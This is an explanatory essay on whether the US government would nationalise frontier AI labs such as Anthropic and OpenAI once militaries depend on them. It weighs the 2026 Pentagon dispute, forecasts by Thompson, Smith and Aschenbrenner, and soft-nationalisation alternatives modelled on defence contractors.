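# Would governments nationalise advanced AI systems once they become essential for military power?

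## What nationalising an AI company would mean

Nationalisation means that a state takes ownership of a company or its key assets, with or without the owners' consent. During 2026 American politicians, executives and commentators argued about whether the frontier labs would be nationalised. These are the companies able to build AI models at or near the current best, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Much of the argument concerns war. States claim a monopoly on force, meaning that only the state, or those it authorises, may use or command organised violence. If armed forces come to depend on a privately owned model, the company's managers gain some influence over what those forces can do, and a government may decide that this is unacceptable.

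According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, nationalising AI companies was a topic for AI safety researchers, scenario writers and officials in classified meetings until a dispute early in 2026 brought it into public view. The US Department of Defense wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's Claude models than the company would accept. Kevin Roose, a host of the podcast Hard Fork, worried that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation, Futurism reported, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not think a takeover was "super likely on the current trajectory".

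By June, nationalisation had become a mainstream political topic. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent public stake in major AI companies, and President Donald Trump said that on economics he and Sanders had certain things "that aren't that far apart", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned against Sanders's proposal (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, had been telling other technology chiefs for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", Fortune (2026) reported.

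Supporters of nationalisation have different motives. Sanders's plan is about who owns the wealth that AI produces. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the labs into public research laboratories if investors abandon them. Only some of the calls for nationalisation treat AI as a weapon. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), for example, likens it to a weapon of mass destruction. Opponents such as Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reply that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. The differences in motive matter for any forecast, because a government's decision to buy shares for the dividends is very little evidence of what it would do for military reasons.

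### What there is to take

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The weights are the easiest of a lab's assets for a state to take, since they are files and can be copied while the company keeps its own copy. But the state would get the model as it stood on that day, and Schneier on Security points out that frontier models lose their value within months, when a newer one appears. A lab's lead depends heavily on the model it will train next, which nobody can seize yet because it doesn't exist. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third, by estimate, for serving customers.

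Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run a model. A state that nationalised Anthropic might gain surprisingly little of it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers own the data centres and processors that Claude runs on, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. When the company listed its shares in November, the analyst Nick Patience put its total compute commitments at roughly $895 billion, with $70 billion due over the next twelve months.

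A government that took over Anthropic would acquire a company that rents its machines, and would take on its bills. To own the machines, it would have to bargain with some of the largest companies in the world or seize the machines from them. This may change somewhat, because Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google DeepMind's parent company does own data centres and chips, but a state could take the lab only by separating it from Google or by taking over Google.

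Some of the staff's know-how is in code, training data and records of experiments, which a state could take possession of. The rest is in the heads of researchers, who can resign.

Buying the company's shares might not give a government control of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special share for the founders that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so a government that bought every ordinary share on the market could still be outvoted. A separate body of trustees with no financial interest elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees but outside shareholders cannot. A government would need the founders' consent or legal compulsion to get control.

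### Access, use, release and ownership

People who say the state must "control" advanced AI may mean any of four things, and a government can have one without the others.

The simplest thing a government could gain is access to the model, perhaps before the public has it. An agency that uses the model through the company's servers can lose access whenever the company chooses. Running a copy on its own secure machines makes that much less likely. Having access is separate from having a say over how the model may be used. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* explains that in January 2026 the Pentagon already had Claude and asked for permission to use it for "all lawful purposes" instead of following Anthropic's usage policy.

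A say over release means deciding whether, when and to whom a company may offer a model. Governments can get it through a release review, in which officials test a model before its developer releases it, or through an export control, which bans supplying a technology to foreigners or requires a licence to do so. The US government owned no part of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two new Anthropic models, but Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them and the company took both offline.

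A government that nationalises an AI company takes on its debts and gains the right to decide everything that contracts and rules don't cover, such as whom to hire, which model to train next, and whether to stop training.

The steps below run from the lightest to the heaviest. One example involves the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Another involves the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June and which sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports the testing agreements.

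| Step | What the state gains | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Knowledge of what labs are building | In 2023 the Biden administration required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results, under the Defense Production Act | The Cairo Review |
| Voluntary testing | An early look at new models | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements with the Commerce Department in 2026 | Axios |
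| Contract terms | Assured use of what it has bought | Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on | White House |
| Restriction on supply | A say over who gets a model | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fortune |
| Compulsion | Work that a company does not want to do | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with "consequences", which observers took to include the Defense Production Act | Astral Codex Ten |
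| Minority shareholding | Part of the profits, perhaps some votes | The US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel | The Cairo Review |
| Half the shares | Half the profits and possibly a veto | Sanders proposed this for major AI companies | Competitive Enterprise Institute |
| Full ownership | Every decision, and every liability | Proposal to convert failed labs into national laboratories | Schneier on Security |

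Many writers call everything above the shareholdings soft nationalisation, meaning that the state gains more control over a company's decisions while ownership stays private. The order is only approximate. A government that can stop a release has more control over a lab, even if it owns no shares, than one with a small stake and no board seat. States can also skip steps or go back down. According to Axios, Trump rescinded the 2023 reporting order on his first day in office, and about fifteen months later his staff were discussing a formal government role in vetting new models. Still, Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, is probably right that nationalisation rarely begins with a seizure, and that subsidies, shareholdings and dependence on government purchases tend to come earlier.

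### An essential technology and an essential supplier

Armed forces use many things they could do without, so "essential for military power" has to mean more than useful. A reasonable test is whether, without the system, the forces could still carry out missions that the state is unwilling to abandon, and if not, how long a replacement would take.

The result of that test depends on whether one imagines losing AI in general or losing one company's model, for which no substitute exists. No army can fight without food or trucks, yet governments mostly buy these from private sellers without much worry, because there are many sellers. People who argue that nationalisation is inevitable often show that AI as a whole is becoming essential and then treat each supplier as essential too.

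A government's motive to seize an AI company that refuses to cooperate depends on how much better that company's model is than the best one available from a willing supplier, and on how long that lead will last. If four labs sell models of about equal quality and one refuses a mission, the Pentagon loses only the time and money it takes to switch to one of the other three, so the motive can be close to zero even when AI decides wars. If only one lab has a model able to break into an adversary's best-defended networks and that lab refuses, the Pentagon loses the whole capability, and the lab's managers hold a veto over part of national defence.

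The most obvious source of such a gap is a better model, but it could also arise because the armed forces have built one company's product so deeply into their systems that an equally good rival would take a year to install. Seizure would be a poor solution to that problem, since the state could sign a second contract and wait for the rival's product to be installed. Alternatively, all the capable labs may refuse the same use, leaving the state with no supplier for it. This looks like a greater threat to private ownership than dependence on one company's product, though the state would still need to take over only one lab.

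American policy in 2026 treats AI as essential but tries to avoid depending on any one supplier. In his June memorandum Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave the security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. The memorandum also allows agencies to develop AI internally. They must ensure, by contract "or other means", that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter a system that troops rely on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, for instance for "operational imperatives", which suggests that some suppliers may be hard to do without, at least for a while.

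### What the armed forces and intelligence agencies used in 2026

The military and intelligence agencies adopted AI unevenly. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that Trump issued the memorandum to speed up their use of AI, and that one of its stated aims was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Agencies whose employees had worse AI at work than at home did not yet depend on frontier models throughout, although particular parts of them did.

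Anthropic's models were the first to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. After the February dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain government work. The military then made wider use of OpenAI's models and struck deals with other firms, but according to press reports it was still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. This is mostly evidence of lock-in, since other firms were willing to sell and the difficulty was in switching. However, Toh and Mullins add that in October it remained unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

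The Maven Smart System, a command platform, turns data from sensors, data brokers and the open web into targeting recommendations. Toh and Mullins write that it has helped US forces carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and that its tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Frontier models are therefore part of how the United States chooses targets, but this does not show how much any strike depended on them, since the platform draws on many other kinds of software and data. Taxpayers' money helped to develop Maven, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The military would probably find Palantir harder to replace than a frontier lab, since it could swap one language model for another without replacing the whole platform.

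Cyber operations come closest to depending on a particular model. Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software, from general release and gave it to selected organisations. According to The Cairo Review, reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency, which both attacks foreign networks and defends American ones, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Axios reported that within about two months of the blacklisting, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation and take on new Anthropic models, which suggests that officials could not easily buy an equivalent elsewhere. But the same report put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 level with Mythos by then, so Anthropic was the only possible supplier only briefly, if ever. Models that are equally good at finding flaws in general may not be equally good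 against the networks the agency cares about, but any evidence on this is classified.

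## The case that states will take over

The best-known versions of this argument came from two newsletter writers, Ben Thompson and Noah Smith, in the first week of March 2026, just after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both argued that the company had misunderstood how states behave. Neither was hostile to it; Thompson wanted Anthropic to remain an American champion, and Smith is a friend of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

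### Thompson's argument from power

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson, who writes about the technology business, says international law has no force of its own because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. In his view, outcomes depend on which states can coerce others. He applies the same reasoning to companies inside a state, and concludes that laws and property rights protect Anthropic only as long as the people with guns go along with them.

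Thompson's main example is Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. He writes that the United States could bomb Iran that weekend but can't do the same to North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If a private company had developed such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had a strong incentive to destroy it. Thompson grants that current models are nowhere near that powerful, but Amodei has argued more loudly than anyone that they are heading there. If they are, the government will care about what Anthropic is allowed to do at all, as well as its terms for selling to the Pentagon.

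Thompson thinks the government will either destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president.

Neither option includes state ownership. Thompson came closer in an interview with the talk show TBPN, where he mentioned the government "just taking it" as one possibility and trying to kill the company as another. He also said that he had meant to describe what would happen and regretted not making this clearer. By calling an independent AI company intolerable, he meant that those in power would not tolerate it. He himself wanted Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance, an issue on which he thought the company had a strong case. In a follow-up, Thompson wrote that Anthropic's fast-growing business made a compromise with the government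 more important.

In the interview he also explained why the conflict arises with AI when it didn't with the atomic bomb. The government built the bomb itself, so there was no private owner to take it from. AI developed more like computer chips. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, decided to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because military orders were guaranteed but small, and chips cost so much to design that Intel needed the largest possible market. AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale. Thompson put typical government contracts in the single-digit billions of dollars and the industry's capital spending at close to a trillion a year, which only sales to everyone can support. So a technology that may come to matter as much as nuclear weapons is private property, and the government is a minor customer. That makes a clash likely, but it also gives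 the government a reason not to frighten off the customers who pay for the models.

### Smith's private nuclear weapon

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Smith accepts Thompson's argument and bases it on the state's monopoly on force. If a private militia can defeat the state, he writes, the state can no longer make laws or protect anyone. American weapons law reflects this by letting citizens own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. The owner of one nuclear bomb couldn't defeat the US military, but the military couldn't stop him from destroying a city.

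People in the AI industry, Amodei included, expect frontier AI to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon, and many expect it to become more powerful than all nuclear weapons combined. If they are right, Smith reasons, a company that demands full control over frontier AI is demanding the right to own nuclear weapons. He argues that if one company alone built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the AI still obeyed its makers, the company's chief executive would in effect rule the world. If several companies built it, their chief executives would be warlords and every government would be subordinate to them. Smith concludes that states will try to seize control of frontier AI "in some way" as soon as it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

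The phrase "in some way" could mean many things. In the rest of the article, Smith asks why the government doesn't regulate AI as a weapon, and there he worries about what customers could do with it. He imagines an angry teenager who gets an AI agent to design a lethal virus and order it from a laboratory. Taking over the company would do little to prevent this unless the state also restricted who could use the model, and it can do that without owning the company. Governments that ban or license guns mostly leave gun makers in private hands.

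### The argument in steps

The reasoning that Thompson and Smith share comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state must keep its monopoly on force.
2. Advanced AI will rival or exceed existing weapons.
3. Anyone who controls such AI privately will therefore hold power that the state cannot accept.
4. So the state will take control of it.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but it implies less state control than it seems to. A state can authorise private firms to build warships and missiles without giving up its monopoly on force.

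The second premise is a forecast, and whether it is true depends partly on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. Smith supports it mainly with the industry's own predictions about its products. Readers who think the labs exaggerate can therefore reject the argument by rejecting this premise, but executives who make these predictions in public will find it harder to object.

The third premise conflates two kinds of power. A lab whose AI could defeat the army would be a rival to the state, while a lab that can only refuse to serve the army is a difficult supplier. Thompson and Smith write mostly about rivals. Anthropic was a difficult supplier in 2026, so the government's treatment of it is weaker evidence for their argument than it appears.

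The conclusion also assumes that officials will notice the danger in time and be able to act. Smith says only that states will try.

### Luckey and democratic accountability

Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, makes a different argument, which would apply even if AI were no more powerful than an ordinary weapon. He says that if executives choose which governments to arm, they control foreign policy, and voters can't remove them as they can a president. He thinks people who want defence companies to set limits beyond the law are really asking for a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). His example is Google, which pulled out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested.

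He also objects on practical grounds. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reported that he fears planners would have to check every operation against five companies' separate sets of conditions. Someone would also have to interpret those conditions. In a post that Thompson quotes, Luckey asks what "autonomous" and "defensive" mean, and whether protecting an asset during an attack counts as defence. If a contract allowed autonomous weapons only for defence, the company and the Pentagon might have to settle such questions during a war.

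Anthropic replies that it never claimed this kind of authority. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, a company that declines to supply a product for two purposes isn't making a military decision. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes at length, thinks the military probably shouldn't agree to such limits, but he points out that the Biden and Trump administrations both did. Ball thinks the department should have cancelled the contract and publicly explained why.

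Luckey makes a strong argument about who should decide how the armed forces use what they buy, but he gives no reason for the state to own the seller. It would be surprising if he did, since he founded Anduril, a private arms company. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, because Anduril's willingness to follow the government's lead helps it compete for Pentagon money.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, separates two of the charges against Anthropic that many commentators merged. One is that the company was naive to set conditions, because the state will inevitably crush any company that does, and the other is that setting conditions was undemocratic. A dictatorship would presumably crush such a company too, so the prediction can be right even where the democratic argument doesn't apply.

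### Aschenbrenner's forecast, two and a half years on

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund focused on AI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that "by 27/28" the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do.

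Like Thompson and Smith, Aschenbrenner finds it absurd that a state would leave a chief executive in charge of something like a nuclear arsenal. He adds that courts, laws and military traditions have restrained the American government for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also has reasons that don't depend on the monopoly on force. He doubts that any private company could protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence without vetting, monitoring and physical security that only the state can provide. He thinks this alone is almost enough to require a government project. And he expects competition to push labs to rush through the most dangerous stage of development.

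He forecast that the state would lead the project, but left open whether this would involve literal nationalisation. The Pentagon could deal with the labs as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, he wrote, or the labs, the cloud companies and the government could form a joint venture.

Aschenbrenner expected the steps towards a state takeover to include a sombre turn in Washington's mood around 2026 or 2027, probably after a frightening demonstration such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself. A milder version of this has happened. Anthropic held back Mythos because it was so good at finding software flaws. On 2 June 2026 President Trump, who had championed deregulation, asked AI companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

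The larger steps had not happened by December 2026. The leading labs were supposed to merge, more or less voluntarily, but they were still competitors. Congress was supposed to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, but private investors and cloud companies were paying for them. There was no public sign that a core team of researchers had moved to a secure site. Less than two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, still treated a government seizure as hypothetical and suggested that the company might have left this risk out of its filing.

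The forecast hasn't failed yet, since Aschenbrenner allowed until 2028. He also expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb, when it set up a committee on uranium in 1939 but launched a full-scale effort only in December 1941. Still, if a merged national project is to be running within two years, some of the groundwork should probably be visible by now. The government has become much more involved with the labs since 2024, roughly as he predicted, but through orders, reviews and contracts with separate companies.

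### What Karp and Altman expect

Alex Karp of Palantir has warned of nationalisation more persistently than any other executive. He argues that public anger will bring it about, an argument that has little to do with the monopoly on force. Fortune (2026) reported that he told a technology summit in March 2026 that the industry would lose its technology if it took away white-collar jobs and also let the military down. Lichtenberg reported that in June he told executives to stop boasting that AI had let them fire people when the real cause might be a stronger competitor. That month he also said that full nationalisation was coming and that Sanders's proposal would soon look moderate, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50% of AI* (2026).

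By September Karp had turned to liability, telling CNBC that AI companies could face unlimited claims for damages unless the government took more responsibility for the risks, according to Stenlund (2026) in *Palantir-vd:ns radikala lösning*. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, reported Karp's view that major AI firms might beg Washington to nationalise them instead of going public, but Anthropic went public two months later.

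Karp says that "we" are going to be nationalised, and Palantir, which owns the Maven targeting platform, could well be one of the companies taken over. But Palantir also supplies the military with software that runs other companies' models, including Claude, so it benefits when those companies accept the Pentagon's terms. His warning that refusal leads to nationalisation pressures them to do so. Karp is also trying to change how executives behave, and if they listened, his prediction would be less likely to come true.

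Sam Altman has been more ambivalent. In a question-and-answer session on X, summarised in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He thought nationalisation fairly unlikely as things stood, but wanted a close partnership between governments and AI companies. OpenAI had just replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's favoured lab, and a developer in the same session asked Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. She said no, because OpenAI controls which models it deploys. Thompson expects the state to find more or less that power intolerable.

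Lichtenberg reported that Altman had also been privately suggesting a government ownership stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill. OpenAI had reasons to want one, since its internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and a government shareholder might bring money and protection from harsher measures. Altman's openness to state ownership therefore suggests that some labs might offer shares before anyone demands them, but it is weak evidence about whether a government would seize a lab against its will.

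### People who want nationalisation

Predictions that the state will take over are easy to confuse with demands that it should. The journalist Spencer Ackerman sounds like Smith when he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its control a matter of sovereignty. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), a follow-up to his original column, proposes using the Defense Production Act to take over the labs without paying their owners. But his purpose is to get the American left used to the idea of taking industries away from oligarchs, and he is as concerned about jobs and freedom as about weapons. He also writes that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. Fraud would undermine Smith's argument, which depends on there being a superweapon for the state to fear, but not Ackerman's, since he objects to the owners' power either way.

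Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also see public ownership as possible, though they disagree with Thompson and Smith about almost everything else. On Schneier on Security, they call the leading models "basically commodities" that perform much alike, and describe AGI as a fanciful goal. Their plan, published in August 2026, applies only if investors abandon the labs. Congress would oversee the research side like a national laboratory, and local or regional bodies would run the computing side like a water or electricity utility. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

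A government would find it much easier to take over a bankrupt lab than to seize a thriving one, so bankruptcy may be one of the more likely routes to public ownership. But investors bought Anthropic's shares in November, so that company, at least, is not in that position.

### From final authority to ownership

The three premises support the conclusion that a state will insist on final authority over AI that is as powerful as a weapon. It will want to decide who may use the AI for violence, and to overrule the company when they disagree. The state would not need to own the company to do this. Under Thompson's first option, Anthropic submits and its shareholders keep their shares. Arms makers already operate this way. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Boeing, which can sell airliners to anyone but stealth fighters only to the government.

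The conclusion that the state will own advanced AI also depends on the premise that only ownership gives the state final authority it can rely on. The best defence of this premise is that a private owner can refuse or delay access, or build in limits, when the state needs the system.

A supplier under contract can still refuse to provide its model. The government could then go to court, but that is little help to a commander who needs the model immediately. Thompson quotes a report by the news site Semafor about a conversation between a Palantir executive and an Anthropic official after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The executive came away worried that Anthropic might resist such uses of its technology, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected to the raid. Even if the executive misunderstood, a military has a problem if it must guess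 whether its supplier will object to an operation.

A company can delay a government's access to its AI without openly refusing it. The company decides when to offer its newest model, and its staff may deliberately work slowly. Some 950 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Slashdot's summary. The government also cannot always stop using a company's model quickly. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, said that it would "obviously" make exceptions if a sensitive operation was under way, as Axios reported.

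Limits inside the model may be the hardest for a government to deal with. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a customer may discover a limit only when the model refuses a request. Thompson understood OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon to mean that the military would judge what was lawful, but OpenAI could still stop its model from carrying out digital surveillance. On TBPN, he compared this to a jailbreak competition with the US government, where a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its limits. A state that owned the lab could decide which requests to train the model to refuse.

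A difference between AI and other weapons also supports this defence. Aschenbrenner notes that American companies make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. An AI lab can't easily work under that rule, because training produces a finished model, which the lab can run immediately if it has the computers. The nearest equivalent would be for the state to take possession of the most dangerous model weights as soon as training ended. That would amount to nationalising the company's key asset, even if the company stayed private.

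A government might settle for its own copy of a model. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a state which holds a model's weights no longer depends on the seller's policies or finances. Grogan mainly means open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and believes that these have caught up with the best commercial ones. Schneier and Sanders put them a few months behind. A state with a copy can keep using that model even if the seller refuses or delays access, and its engineers might be able to train away some of the model's limits. But the copy doesn't guarantee access to the next model. Whether the state needs more than a copy therefore depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive in war.

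Government ownership wouldn't end refusal either. Researchers can resign, and public employees sometimes disobey. Aschenbrenner lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the safeguards that make government control acceptable. So the argument works only if a state's own employees would refuse it less often than a company would. This is plausible for soldiers, who are under military discipline, but much less so for AI researchers with offers from other labs.

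Amodei complained that the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The two are hard to reconcile as official findings, but a government can have both motives, and a takeover makes most sense when it needs a lab that it can't rely on. If it fears a lab that it doesn't need, it can break the company, as in Thompson's second option, and if it trusts a lab that it needs, it can keep buying. In February 2026 the Pentagon plainly didn't trust Anthropic, but it may not have needed the company either, since OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon the same day the government broke with Anthropic.

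## The case that ownership will stay private

Some writers expect AI labs to stay private because a government can get what it wants from a lab without owning it. Others think private ownership protects citizens from the state, and expect enough investors, judges, voters and customers to defend it. The two groups often want different things. Someone who thinks government ownership is unnecessary may be happy to see government inspectors in every lab, which would alarm most people who value private ownership as a check on the state.

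### Control without ownership

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers answered Aschenbrenner's forecast of a new Manhattan Project with a theory they called soft nationalisation. They thought his forecast was misleading because AI had already attracted more than $1 trillion of private money, involved tens of thousands of people, and did not closely resemble any industry a state had nationalised before. They expected the US government to tighten its control over the labs gradually as its security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

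The paper lists thirteen kinds of policy lever, most with options ranging from mild to drastic. The table shows six of them, with cases where the US government had already done something similar.

| What the state would control | Mild version | Drastic version | American precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | Reports on key figures and incidents | Officials permanently stationed in the lab | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |
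| Management | Official advisers | Government approves or appoints the executives | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Training of new models | Reports of large training runs | A ban above a set size | The moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous |
| Customers | Identity checks | A state agency as the only distributor | The Energy Department's handling of uranium |
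| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory work for the state | Travel limits on Manhattan Project scientists |
| Shares | A minority stake | A complete buyout | The railway company Conrail, 1976 |

Government control could also extend to compute. Officials might begin with a register of chips and end up deciding how much computing power each lab gets, or owning the largest clusters themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government which monopolised the necessary computing power could in effect ban everyone else from training frontier models without nationalising any AI company. The owners would keep their shares, so a forecast that ownership will stay private could come true even if they had lost most of what made ownership worth having.

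The researchers expected Washington to stop short of a takeover mainly because some combination of milder measures would nearly always meet the government's security needs. They also thought that American policymakers credit competition between private firms with putting the country ahead, and would not want to end it. The size of the companies was another obstacle they pointed to. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were hard to separate from the rest of the business. The researchers could not see a legal or affordable way for the government to acquire Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which was then worth $3 trillion.

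The theory covers so much, from government contracts to buyouts, that it can hardly turn out to be wrong. Early readers objected that a contract or an ordinary inspection hardly counts as nationalisation of any kind, since most industries are subject to a good deal of regulation, and the researchers agreed. The theory also includes majority shareholdings and complete buyouts, which are nationalisation in the usual sense. It would be better to test the narrower claim that the government will get the control it wants without buying a majority of any frontier lab. Nothing had contradicted that claim by December 2026.

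The researchers did describe one case where they thought the state would buy a company outright. In their scenario, set in 2035, a biotechnology start-up develops an AI tool for designing vaccines, which turns out to make bioweapons easy to design too. The government buys out the shareholders, takes over the staff and bans similar research elsewhere. The start-up is a convenient target because it is small and has one dangerous product. A frontier lab's dangerous abilities are part of a general product that businesses across the economy use, so a government that wanted to keep those abilities from the public would have to disrupt those businesses or find a way to separate the dangerous abilities from the rest of the product.

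### How control might escalate

Two years later, with more evidence available, an essay in the Cairo Review made much the same forecast. It predicts that the American government's control over the labs will build up in stages. In the first, visibility, officials learn what the labs are doing through reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. In the second, conditional permission, they also get a say over who may use the riskiest models and whether a company may publish its weights, and possibly get access to training runs. In the third, operational integration, labs develop some models in classified programmes, the armed forces come to depend on those models, and the government directs part of the labs' capacity and gives the labs priority for chips and power. The essay expects outright nationalisation to become a serious option only if all this disappoints the government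 or a crisis intervenes.

By the middle of 2026, the American government had parts of all three stages in place. Companies were giving it early access to new models for testing, it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency. It had not followed the stages in order or completed any of them, and much of what it had done was voluntary or improvised. According to the essay, soft nationalisation may advance more through reactions to successive crises than through legislation. The stages are therefore more useful as a description of what governments want than as a timetable.

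Four things could push Washington further, according to the essay:

- A model crosses a recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking, biology or doing AI research by itself, especially if its own developer says that general release is unsafe.
- The government loses sight of what is happening, and learns too late of a big training run or a jump in ability.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for work such as cyber operations, targeting or logistics.
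- A foreign shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its military in a threatening way.

The essay lists military dependence, but predicts that a dependent state would demand assured access and the right to override the company rather than ownership. Trump's June memorandum makes roughly those demands. The essay identifies a sudden leap in capability, large enough to upset ordinary political calculations, as what could change the outcome. If that's right, whether AI becomes essential for military power is the wrong thing to watch. Armed forces can come to depend on a supplier gradually, and governments have plenty of practice in managing that, but a sudden leap would leave them no time to negotiate.

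The essay raises this concern about the American case, where the labs may keep too much independence until a crisis forces the government into a rushed intervention on doubtful legal grounds. That possibility is a problem for predictions of gradual escalation, because the gradual path is only likely if the warnings arrive one at a time and officials act on them. The essay mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and treats it as early contingency planning.

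### The defence contractor as a model

Both the researchers and the Cairo Review compare the labs' future to that of private arms makers. One such company is Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter and had sales of $75 billion in 2025. It made 73 percent of its 2024 sales to the US government, including 65 percent to the Pentagon, according to its risk disclosures in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, and it warns shareholders that a change in the government's priorities could seriously hurt the business. Lockheed Martin's *2025 Annual Report* describes seven-year agreements with the Pentagon to triple production of the PAC-3 MSE missile interceptor and quadruple production of the THAAD interceptor. The government can therefore reshape the company's factories through contracts, and it has no obvious reason to own the company as well.

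The Cairo Review predicts a similar regime for frontier labs. They would stay privately owned, but their staff would hold security clearances, the labs would have to report to the government, and government orders would take priority in a crisis. It argues that this fits the American system better than state ownership. A takeover would also raise questions about compensation, liability, patents and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly.

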